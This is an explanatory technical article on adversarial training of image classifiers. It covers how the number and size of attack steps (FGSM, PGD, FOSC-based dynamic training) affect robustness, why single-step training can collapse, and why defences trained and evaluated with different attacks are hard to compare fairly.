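# Attack steps in adversarial training and the fair comparison of robustness defences

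## What adversarial training is and what an attack step does

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input so that the model tends to get it wrong, and the model learns from the altered input with the correct label. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts the method among the most promising protections against manipulated inputs, though it reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary ones. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, calls it the most reliable defence known.

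An attack step is one gradient computation, which shows how the model's error responds to small changes in the input, followed by one change to the input. Some developers train against an attack of a single step and others against seven, ten or more, which makes published results hard to compare. Suppose one team trains against ten steps and reports that its model still classifies 50% of test images correctly under attack, while a second team trains against one step and reports 45%. The five-point gap may come from a better idea in the first defence or simply from the nine additional steps, and readers cannot tell which from the percentages alone. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, describe a "crisis of comparability" in research on fast adversarial training and trace it to differences in network architecture, training settings and additional data; unequal numbers of attack steps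 add to the problem.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and described how a carefully chosen change to an image, too small for a person to notice, can alter a network's prediction. NIST calls feeding such inputs to a fully trained model an evasion attack.

No defence resists every attacker, so developers have to state which attackers a defence is meant to resist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes this statement, called the threat model, as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most work on image classifiers, the attacker's goal is to cause any misclassification. The attacker knows the model's architecture and weights (a "white-box" attack) and can therefore compute gradients. The perturbation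 budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker can change the image.

The usual budget caps the change to each single pixel value. Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of $d$ numbers, and let $\delta$ be the perturbation, a list of the same length that the attacker adds to it. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such numbers. The attacker must satisfy

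$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon ,$$

so every pixel value may change at once, provided that none changes by more than ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, set ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. Some authors keep the scale from 0 to 255 and write ε = 8 for the same budget. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the leaderboard uses 4/255. A robust accuracy at 4/255 and one at 8/255 answer different questions, whatever the number of steps behind them.

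Researchers set these limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that the per-pixel limit poorly matches real threats because a real attacker has no reason to obey it. They defend it because it is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### The min–max objective

Ordinary training searches for weights that make the average error small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that objective:

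$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct label. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of inputs and labels, which in practice is replaced by the average over the training set. $L$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause on a given input, and training looks for the weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss on an input is small enough, no perturbation within the budget can make the model misclassify it.

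Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so training uses a perturbation that an attack algorithm finds in a limited number of steps. The number of steps is not part of the objective. Training with one step and training with ten therefore have the same objective but differ in how closely they approximate the maximum.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, makes the approximation in a single attack step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it by treating the loss as linear in the neighbourhood of the input:

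$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta^{\top} g, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The gradient $g$ has one entry for each pixel value, and the sign of that entry shows whether raising the value would raise or lower the loss. Each pixel value has its own limit, so under the linear approximation the attacker does best by moving all of them the full distance ε in the harmful direction:

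$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The estimated loss then rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, but the sum has a term for every pixel, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a linear model, whose output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$ when it has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. For logistic regression, FGSM gives the exact worst case. A deep network is only approximately linear, and only near $x$, so a full-sized step can raise the loss by less than the estimate.

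Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several steps and computes a fresh gradient before each. PGD-K, the version with $K$ steps, starts from a perturbation $\delta^{(0)}$, usually a random one within the budget, and repeats the following update for $t = 0, 1, \dots, K-1$:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

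The step size α sets how far one step moves each pixel value. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns the perturbation to the allowed region. With a per-pixel budget, it clips the perturbation, so any entry above ε becomes ε and any entry below −ε becomes −ε. Implementations commonly also keep the altered image within the valid range of pixel values.

Suppose the perturbation to a single pixel value starts at a random +5, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. A positive gradient sign moves it to +7. A second positive sign would move it to +9, but clipping brings it back to +8. All the other pixel values have also moved, which can change the gradient's sign at the new point. If it does, the third step lowers the perturbation to +6. FGSM cannot make this correction because it uses only the gradient at the starting point.

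A random start needs no gradient and so does not count as a step. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, write most single-step attacks in one general form,

$$\delta = \psi\Big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the starting noise and $\psi$ is either clipping or no operation at all. With no noise, no clipping and α = ε, the formula reduces to FGSM. Uniform noise within the budget, followed by clipping, gives FGSM with a random start, which is the same thing as PGD-1. The method that de Jorge and colleagues propose, N-FGSM, draws noise of up to 2ε by default and omits the clipping, so a training perturbation can reach 3ε in a single pixel value. Two defences that both count as single-step may thus differ in starting point and step size, and even in how large a change the model meets during training.

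Attacks with the same number of steps can also maximise different things. Chang, He and Li (2018), in *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks*, start with an FGSM step. Their second step starts from the resulting image and looks for a nearby one on which the model's predicted probabilities differ as much as possible from those on the FGSM image. This takes two gradient computations, as PGD-2 does, but the second step of PGD-2 would continue to raise the loss on the correct label.

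### One training iteration

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) describe adversarial training with PGD as a short loop. One pass through the loop processes a batch of images as follows.

1. Draw the images and their labels, and give each image a starting perturbation.
2. Hold the weights θ fixed. Compute the loss on the altered images and its gradient with respect to δ, move δ by α, and clip. Do this $K$ times.
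3. Hold the final δ fixed. Compute the loss on the altered images once more, this time with its gradient with respect to the weights, and update $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \lambda \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$, where λ is the learning rate.
4. Discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

The attack takes $K$ gradient computations and the weight update takes one, so the computation needed for training grows with the number of attack steps. The weights change slightly after each batch, so the attack has to start again for the next one.

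The weight update treats the final δ as a constant, although δ depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which states that, for a smooth loss and an exact maximiser, the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at that maximiser. Neural networks contain components that are not smooth, and an attack finds only an approximate maximiser, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the procedure's success in practice. The theorem offers least support when the attack is weakest, which is a reason for caution about training with a one-step attack.

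Recipes also differ in which images the model learns from, so two defences trained with the same number of attack steps may still have different objectives. Mądry and colleagues train on the altered images alone. Goodfellow and colleagues give equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on altered images, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) does the same with a 20-step training attack.

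### Training attack and evaluation attack

After training, researchers attack the finished model to measure its robustness. This evaluation attack has its own number of steps, which don't change the model's weights. The evaluation produces two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it still classifies correctly under a named evaluation attack.

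The name of the attack belongs to the definition, because the quantity of real interest is out of reach. Ideally, an input would count as robust only if the model classified it correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, a classifier $f$ and an attack $A$ that returns the perturbation $A(x_i)$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+A(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

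where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The left side is the true robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues note is NP-hard to compute even for networks with a single layer. The right side is what an experiment measures. It is an upper bound, since an attack that fails to find a damaging perturbation has not proved that none exists. A poor attack leaves the bound loose and makes the model look better than it is.

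To reduce the room for such error, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that users don't need to tune. An input counts as robust only if the model withstands all four.

Training and evaluation attacks often carry the same kind of label. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, "PGD-20" is the training attack, while Pan and Yao use PGD-20 for evaluation. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports the "PGD-50-10 accuracy" of a model that underwent "PGD-10 AT". The first label describes an evaluation attack with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, the second a training attack with 10 steps, so the number 10 counts restarts in one label and steps in the other. Within a single study the two step counts usually differ:

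| Study | Steps of the training attack | Steps of the PGD evaluation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7 | 20 in the hardest test |
| Wong and colleagues, main method | 1 | 50, with 10 restarts |
| de Jorge and colleagues, main method | 1 | 50, with 10 restarts |
| Pan and Yao | 1 for most methods | 10, 20 and 50 |

Pan and Yao also run PGD-10 on held-out images during training to decide which saved version of the model to keep. These attack steps affect the final result but don't produce any training inputs.

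The example of the two teams also doesn't specify which attack each team used for its measurement. If the first team measured its 50% with a short PGD attack and the second measured its 45% with AutoAttack, the second model may well be more robust, even though it was trained with a single attack step.

### From one step to many and back

The earliest method for finding adversarial examples used an optimisation procedure that took too much computation to repeat throughout training. FGSM, introduced in 2014, was fast enough, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it for the first practical adversarial training. Wong and colleagues recount that stronger attacks, which took several smaller FGSM steps, soon defeated models trained with a single step, and that researchers came to regard single-step training as ineffective. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used PGD, a multi-step attack, in training, and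 multi-step training became the standard.

Researchers returned to single-step attacks because PGD training takes so much computation. In 2019, a method called "free" adversarial training reduced the computation by using each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights. Wong and colleagues returned to plain FGSM in 2020, added a random start, and argued that this was enough to make it a serious alternative to PGD training. Many variants have appeared since, and Pan and Yao compare more than twenty fast methods. Reducing computation is still the motive. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SORA* that the repeated gradient steps of PGD training severely limit its use on large datasets and deep networks. Much of the newer work also aims to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks that mainly affects single-step training.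 Developers of these methods routinely compare them with PGD training as the reference, so comparisons between defences that use different numbers of attack steps in training are common.

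## How step count and step size set the strength of the training attack

A training attack is strong when its perturbations bring the loss close to the highest value that the budget allows. Its strength depends on both the number of steps and their size. Ten steps can be so small that most pixel values stay well inside their limits, or so large that they jump back and forth across the point where the loss peaks. Strength also depends on where the attack starts and on how the loss varies within the allowed region, and this variation changes as the model learns.

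### Straight and curved losses

One step is enough when the gradient $g$ is the same everywhere in the allowed region. The linear approximation behind FGSM is then exact, so its single step of size ε reaches the highest loss in that region.

On a curved loss, FGSM can choose a good direction and still go too far. Write $s=\operatorname{sign}(g)$ for the direction and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. After the attack has moved every pixel value by a distance $t$ along $s$, the loss is approximately

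$$L(\theta,x,y)+t\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\,t^2\,s^{\top}Hs ,$$

where $\|g\|_1=\sum_i|g_i|$. If $s^{\top}Hs$ is negative, this estimate rises until $t^*=\|g\|_1/|s^{\top}Hs|$ and falls afterwards. FGSM overshoots whenever $t^*$ is smaller than ε. A multi-step attack computes a new gradient along the way and can turn back.

An example with a single pixel value, a budget of 8 and a start at δ = 0 shows both cases. The curved loss $L(\delta)=\delta-\delta^2/10$ peaks at 2.5 when δ = 5. One step of 8 passes the peak and ends at a loss of 1.6. Steps of 2 reach δ = 4 after two steps and then alternate between δ = 4 and δ = 6, which both have a loss of 2.4. On the straight loss $L(\delta)=\delta$, one step of 8 reaches a loss of 8, while two steps of 2 reach only 4.

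| Attack | Final δ, curved loss | Curved loss | Final δ, straight loss | Straight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step of 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 steps of 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 steps of 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 steps of 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 steps of 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 | 8 |

More steps can make the attack stronger or weaker. On the curved loss, for example, a second step of 8 returns the attack to the clean image. Smaller steps get closer to the peak of the loss, but the attack needs more of them to cover the same distance.

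The same alternation can trap an attack on a real network. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this by drawing a random step size for each pixel value at each step. The CIFAR-10 model released by Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 47.04% under a 20-step evaluation attack with fixed step sizes, and 45.92% with random ones. At 100 steps the difference was 0.09 percentage points. Tuning the fixed step size also made ordinary PGD stronger.

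### Reach and projection

PGD-K can move a pixel value by at most $K\alpha$. Starting from the clean image, it can bring a pixel value to its limit only if

$$K\alpha \ge \varepsilon .$$

This reach condition matters most when the loss is nearly linear, because the maximum then lies at a corner of the allowed region, with every pixel value at a limit. An attack that starts at the opposite corner needs $K\alpha\ge2\varepsilon$ to get there. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 12 steps of ε/6, which can reach the surface of the allowed region from any starting point if the gradient keeps its direction.

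PGD-2 with α = ε/2 just meets the condition. From the clean image, the first step moves each pixel value halfway to one of its limits. The second step either takes the value to that limit, if the gradient has the same sign as before, or returns it to its original value, if the sign has changed.

An attack can meet the condition and still be weak, as the row with two steps of 8 shows. Wang and colleagues trained models against 20-step PGD with step sizes from ε/8 to ε. Steps of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust models and ε/8 the least robust, although 20 steps of ε/8 add up to 2.5ε. When they fixed the step size at ε/6 and raised the number of steps from 10 to 40, robustness barely changed.

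Projection also makes the nominal step size misleading, because clipping discards whatever part of a step would cross a limit. Suppose that a pixel value starts at a uniformly random point between −ε and ε, and that this start doesn't affect the sign of its gradient. The room left in the harmful direction is then uniform between 0 and 2ε, and a single step of size α ≤ 2ε moves the pixel value by an average of

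$$\alpha-\frac{\alpha^2}{4\varepsilon}.$$

When FGSM starts from uniform random noise, clipping the perturbation to the budget ε shortens the step. A step of ε moves each pixel value by only 0.75ε on average. The step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommend moves it by 0.86ε, so at a budget of 8/255, a nominal step of 10/255 moves it by about 6.9/255. de Jorge and colleagues measured this shortening and found that clipping makes the final perturbation more like pure noise. Clipping also lowered robustness in their experiments, more so as the starting noise grew.

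### Random starts

Researchers first added random starts to keep irregularities in the loss near the clean image from misdirecting single-step attacks. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-in-Batch*, trace the idea to R+FGSM, which first moves every pixel value up or down at random by the same fixed amount. Wong and colleagues replaced this with uniform noise, which can start the attack anywhere in the allowed region. In multi-step training, Mądry and colleagues draw one new random start each time an image is used. They see no benefit in restarting the attack several times on the same batch, since the next pass through the data brings another start.

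Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help single-step training by making the perturbations more varied. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tests this idea by removing the variety from PGD-10 training, moving every pixel value to one of its two limits after the last step. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so training didn't need pixel values between those limits.

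The study's own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. For uniform noise followed by a clipped step of size α, the mean squared length of the perturbation is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2=d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With α = 1.25ε this corresponds to a typical change of 0.89ε per pixel value, or about 7/255 at a budget of 8/255. FGSM always changes every pixel value by the full ε. Shorter perturbations suit a single-step attack because the linear approximation is more accurate for them. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness produced a robust accuracy of 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Plain FGSM with the full step of 8/255 produced 36.35%. All three figures come from training with early stopping.

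Length can't be the whole explanation, however. The N-FGSM perturbations of de Jorge and colleagues have a mean squared length of $\tfrac73 d\varepsilon^2$, more than twice that of FGSM, yet training on them still produces models that withstand multi-step attacks. In their plots, the loss near an image looks almost linear after N-FGSM training. They suggest that strong noise smooths the loss during training, which would make a single step more accurate despite the longer perturbation.

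TRADES, a widely used method, has to start its training attack slightly away from the clean image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes TRADES as minimising the loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images. The training attack maximises that difference. At the clean image the difference is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and gives the attack no direction. TRADES therefore starts by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about 3% of its perturbation budget of 0.031.

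Papers don't always describe an attack's starting point correctly. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) points out that the code for testing TRADES models used a random start that the TRADES paper had not described. It retests the models with a random start.

An attack can also use several starts per image, which its step count doesn't show. Wu and colleagues make *m* copies of each image, divide the range of each pixel value into *m* intervals and start each copy in a different interval. Combined with N-FGSM, this is still single-step training, but it takes *m* gradient computations per image.

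### Settings in standard recipes

The second-to-last column of the table divides the total distance $K\alpha$ by the budget. Reaching a limit from the clean image requires a value of at least 1, and a value of 2 is enough from any starting point within the budget.

| Recipe | Budget ε | Steps K | Step size α | Kα/ε | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 7 | 2/255 | 1.75 | Random |
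| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1.33 | Random |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 10 | 0.007 | 2.26 | Clean image plus slight Gaussian noise |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | ε/4 | 2.5 | Uniform within ±ε |
| PGD-2 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* | 1/255 to 16/255 | 2 | ε/2 | 1 | Clean image |
| PGD-10 in the same study | 1/255 to 16/255 | 10 | 2ε/10 | 2 | Clean image |
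| PGD-10 in de Jorge and colleagues | 2/255 to 16/255 | 10 | 2/255 | 10 to 1.25 | One start, no restarts |
| N-FGSM, default | 2/255 to 16/255 | 1 | ε | 1 | Uniform within ±2ε, no clipping |

The 40-step MNIST recipe covers less distance relative to its budget than the seven-step CIFAR-10 recipe. The CIFAR-10 steps add up to 14/255, while the lower and upper limits on the change to each pixel value are 16/255 apart. With a uniform start, about one pixel value in eight begins too far from the limit in the gradient's direction to reach it, even if the gradient never changes sign.

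The two baselines, both called PGD-10, behave differently as the budget ε grows. In the first, the step size grows in proportion to ε, so the ten steps can cover a total distance of 2ε at any budget. In the second, the step size stays at 2/255. At a budget of 2/255, one step can move from the clean image to the limit, and all ten can cover 10ε. At 16/255, all ten can cover only 1.25ε. A defence that looks better than the second baseline at large budgets is therefore being compared with a model whose training attack had less reach than the first baseline's.

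### How training changes the loss that the attack meets

The attack's step count and step size usually stay fixed throughout training, but the shape of the loss changes. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tracks this shape with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. Gradient alignment is 1 when the loss is linear within the budget and 0 when the gradients are at right angles.

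A newly initialised ResNet-18, a common image classifier, scored about 0.85, so one step was a reasonable attack at first. During FGSM training with a budget of 8/255, the average loss under PGD stayed within 5% of the loss under FGSM for more than 20 epochs (passes through the training data), so extra steps would have added little. Around epoch 23, catastrophic overfitting occurred. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch, and FGSM no longer found damaging perturbations that PGD could find. In PGD-10 training, alignment declined gradually.

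The strength of a one-step attack also depends on the perturbation budget ε. Mądry and colleagues observe that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD. One step may therefore be a strong training attack at 2/255 and a weak one at 16/255 on the same kind of network.

### Measuring convergence instead of counting steps

If the same recipe can be strong in one epoch and weak in another, it makes sense to measure how good its perturbations are. Wang and colleagues propose the First-Order Stationary Condition, or FOSC. With $g$ now the gradient at the current perturbation δ, it is

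$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(\delta'-\delta)^{\top}g=\sum_i|g_i|\,\big(\varepsilon-\delta_i\operatorname{sign}(g_i)\big).$$

This is the largest further increase in loss possible within the budget, as estimated from the current gradient. Each pixel value contributes the size of its gradient multiplied by the distance it can still move in the direction that increases the loss. The sum is zero if every pixel value with a nonzero gradient has already reached its limit in that direction, or if the gradient is zero.

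In the curved example, FOSC is 9.6 after one step of 8, 0.8 at δ = 4 and zero at the peak. It is 2.8 at δ = 6, even though the loss there is the same as at δ = 4, so FOSC doesn't measure how far the loss is from its maximum. A FOSC of zero doesn't prove that the attack has succeeded either. For the TRADES attack, FOSC is zero at the clean image, where the loss that the attack tries to maximise is at its lowest.

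FOSC tracked the strength of perturbations well. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, attacked it with PGD-10 and sorted the resulting images into 20 groups by FOSC. As FOSC decreased across the groups, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly. FOSC also separated training runs with different step sizes. The more robust models had FOSC values closer to zero in the last epoch, while their loss distributions were almost identical.

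FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, so the attack converged easily at first and less well later. Wang and colleagues suspected that well-converged perturbations did not help early in training. They replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final model was more robust.

Their method, dynamic adversarial training, sets a FOSC threshold of 0.5 at the start of training and lowers it steadily to zero by epoch 100. After each attack step, the algorithm stops perturbing the images whose FOSC has fallen below the threshold, and no image gets more than ten steps. The number of steps therefore varies between images and over the course of training.

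Wang and colleagues compared it with standard PGD training and with curriculum training, an earlier method that increases the number of steps as training proceeds. They object to the curriculum because extra steps may overshoot, and they found that perturbations made with the same number of steps varied widely in FOSC value. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. C&W is an evaluation attack that maximises a different loss.

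| Training method | Small network: clean | PGD-20 | C&W | Wide network: clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.31 | 40.02 | 36.33 | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Curriculum | 72.40 | 40.12 | 35.77 | 77.43 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Dynamic | 72.17 | 42.40 | 37.26 | 85.03 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

Dynamic training gained 2.4 and 2.9 points over standard training under PGD-20, but 0.9 and 0.5 points under C&W. Some of the benefit may therefore be specific to PGD with the usual loss. The standard-training results for the wide network are those Mądry and colleagues published for their own model, so other differences between the training runs may also have contributed. The experiments predate AutoAttack.

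Wang and colleagues also prove that if the attack brings FOSC below a tolerance ρ on every image, training approaches a stationary point of the robust objective, up to an error proportional to ρ. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave within the budget around each image, which would give it a single peak there. However, Mądry and colleagues had found many separate peaks around the images they examined, with lower loss between them. The theorem therefore gives a reason why the attack's convergence should matter, but it doesn't guarantee anything for networks like theirs.

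Other rules for ending an attack early can leave it too weak. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* ends the attack soon after the model first misclassifies the image. Its variant for TRADES allows at most ten steps, and the number of extra steps after the first error rises from zero to three during training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested this kind of stopping in PGD training. Clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to about 86%, and accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than one point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to about 46%. This rule differs from a FOSC threshold because a misclassified image can still be far from the highest loss within the budget, so the result doesn't count directly against dynamic training.

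FOSC can also reveal that a training attack has stopped working. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) combine it with a second measure, the average cosine similarity between the gradient signs at different steps of an attack. If the loss is linear, the signs never change and the similarity is 1. They trained TRADES models on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and changed only the random seed between runs.

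| Run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 10.42% |

The unstable run looked better under PGD-10 but was about half as robust under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which misleading gradients weaken an attack and make a vulnerable model look robust. A black-box attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered the unstable model's accuracy far more than PGD-10 did. FOSC rose sharply and the similarity of the gradient signs changed abruptly in the same epoch, while PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fluctuated only slightly. At times the model classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones.

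Seven of ten seeds produced such a gap at these settings, which used batches of 256 images. All ten did with batches of 128, and none did with batches of 512. As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose monitoring FOSC during training and adding Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever it exceeds a threshold.

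## Why training on one attack step can collapse

Single-step training can end in an extreme case of gradient masking. For many epochs the model resists both FGSM and PGD. Then, often within a single epoch, its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero, while accuracy under the single-step training attack stays high or rises. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model does well on training data and worse on new data, but here accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images too.

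A slightly more curved version of the earlier one-pixel loss shows how a model can resist FGSM but fail against PGD. With a budget of 8 and a loss of $L(\delta)=\delta-\delta^2/8$, FGSM moves to δ = 8, where the loss is zero, the same as on the clean image. PGD with steps of 2 stops at δ = 4, where the loss peaks at 2, and training on the FGSM image does nothing to lower that peak.

### Early evidence

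*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported a warning sign before anyone had described the collapse. A model trained and tested with FGSM classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 86.2% to 88.7% of perturbed ones. Although an attack should make images harder to classify, FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. The paper called this label leaking and advised against testing robustness with FGSM.

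Mądry and colleagues observed the same effect a year later and also tested the models with PGD. At large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images had no robustness to PGD. The researchers suggested that FGSM produces too narrow a set of perturbations, which a network can learn to handle without becoming robust to others. Their FGSM-trained networks also did poorly on clean images, whereas in most later experiments clean accuracy stayed high or rose during the collapse.

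### The collapse, batch by batch

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports a run in which gradient alignment collapsed around epoch 23. At the same time, test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD and rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. A training loop that computes only FGSM perturbations would therefore have recorded a large improvement.

Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. The collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. The table compares the last checkpoint before the collapse in one run with the checkpoint after it.

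| Measurement | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 evaluation | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Measured with checkpoints every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall lasted about 75 batches. In other closely recorded runs, the cosine provided some warning, declining from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell. That decline was too brief to show up in measurements taken once per epoch.

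The images became vulnerable at different times. About 16% of the initially robust ones did so at least 100 batches before the median image. These had smaller margins in the healthy model, meaning the correct class's score led the next-highest score by less. The order was partly the same in a second training run, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

After the collapse, the training attack makes images barely harder to classify, so the model is effectively training on clean data. Pan's account explains why clean accuracy rises. The training metrics don't reveal the problem, and an evaluation attack with only a few steps can miss it too.

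### Random starts

Wong and colleagues set out to explain why "free" adversarial training, which also uses single FGSM steps, produced models that withstood PGD. They noticed that it starts each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. Since that perturbation was made for other images, it has no obvious value as a starting point, so they suspected that any start away from the clean image would help. Their CIFAR-10 experiments at a budget of 8/255 supported this.

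| Start of the training attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 with 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Clean image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Uniform noise | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Uniform noise | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Uniform noise | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
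| Uniform noise, training stopped early | 16/255 | 70.93% | 40.38% |

A step of 16/255 is twice the budget, so wherever the attack starts, every pixel value ends up at one of its limits after clipping. The training images then have no intermediate perturbations, just as with plain FGSM, and training collapses again.

Models that don't collapse are genuinely robust. For small networks trained on MNIST, Wong and colleagues used an exact solver to check every perturbation within a budget of 0.1. It certified 96.8% of test images for the network trained with FGSM and a random start, and 96.7% for the one trained with PGD. Gradient masking can't produce this result, because the solver doesn't rely on finding a successful attack.

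However, random starts only move the collapse to larger budgets. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* found that random starts raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. Stopping training early preserved some robustness, but at 16/255 the early-stopped model reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% after PGD-10 training.

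### Larger noise without clipping

Clipping makes the noise and the attack share one perturbation budget, which shortens the attack step after a random start. de Jorge and colleagues removed this constraint by treating the noise as data augmentation, applied to the training image before the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, can therefore use noise of up to 2ε, take a full step of ε from the noisy image and leave the result unclipped.

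The noise has to grow with the step size. At a budget of ε = 8/255, training with noise of size ε and a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD. When the step was raised to 1.5ε with the same noise, accuracy fell to zero. Larger steps without noise also failed, so the benefit doesn't come from longer perturbations alone.

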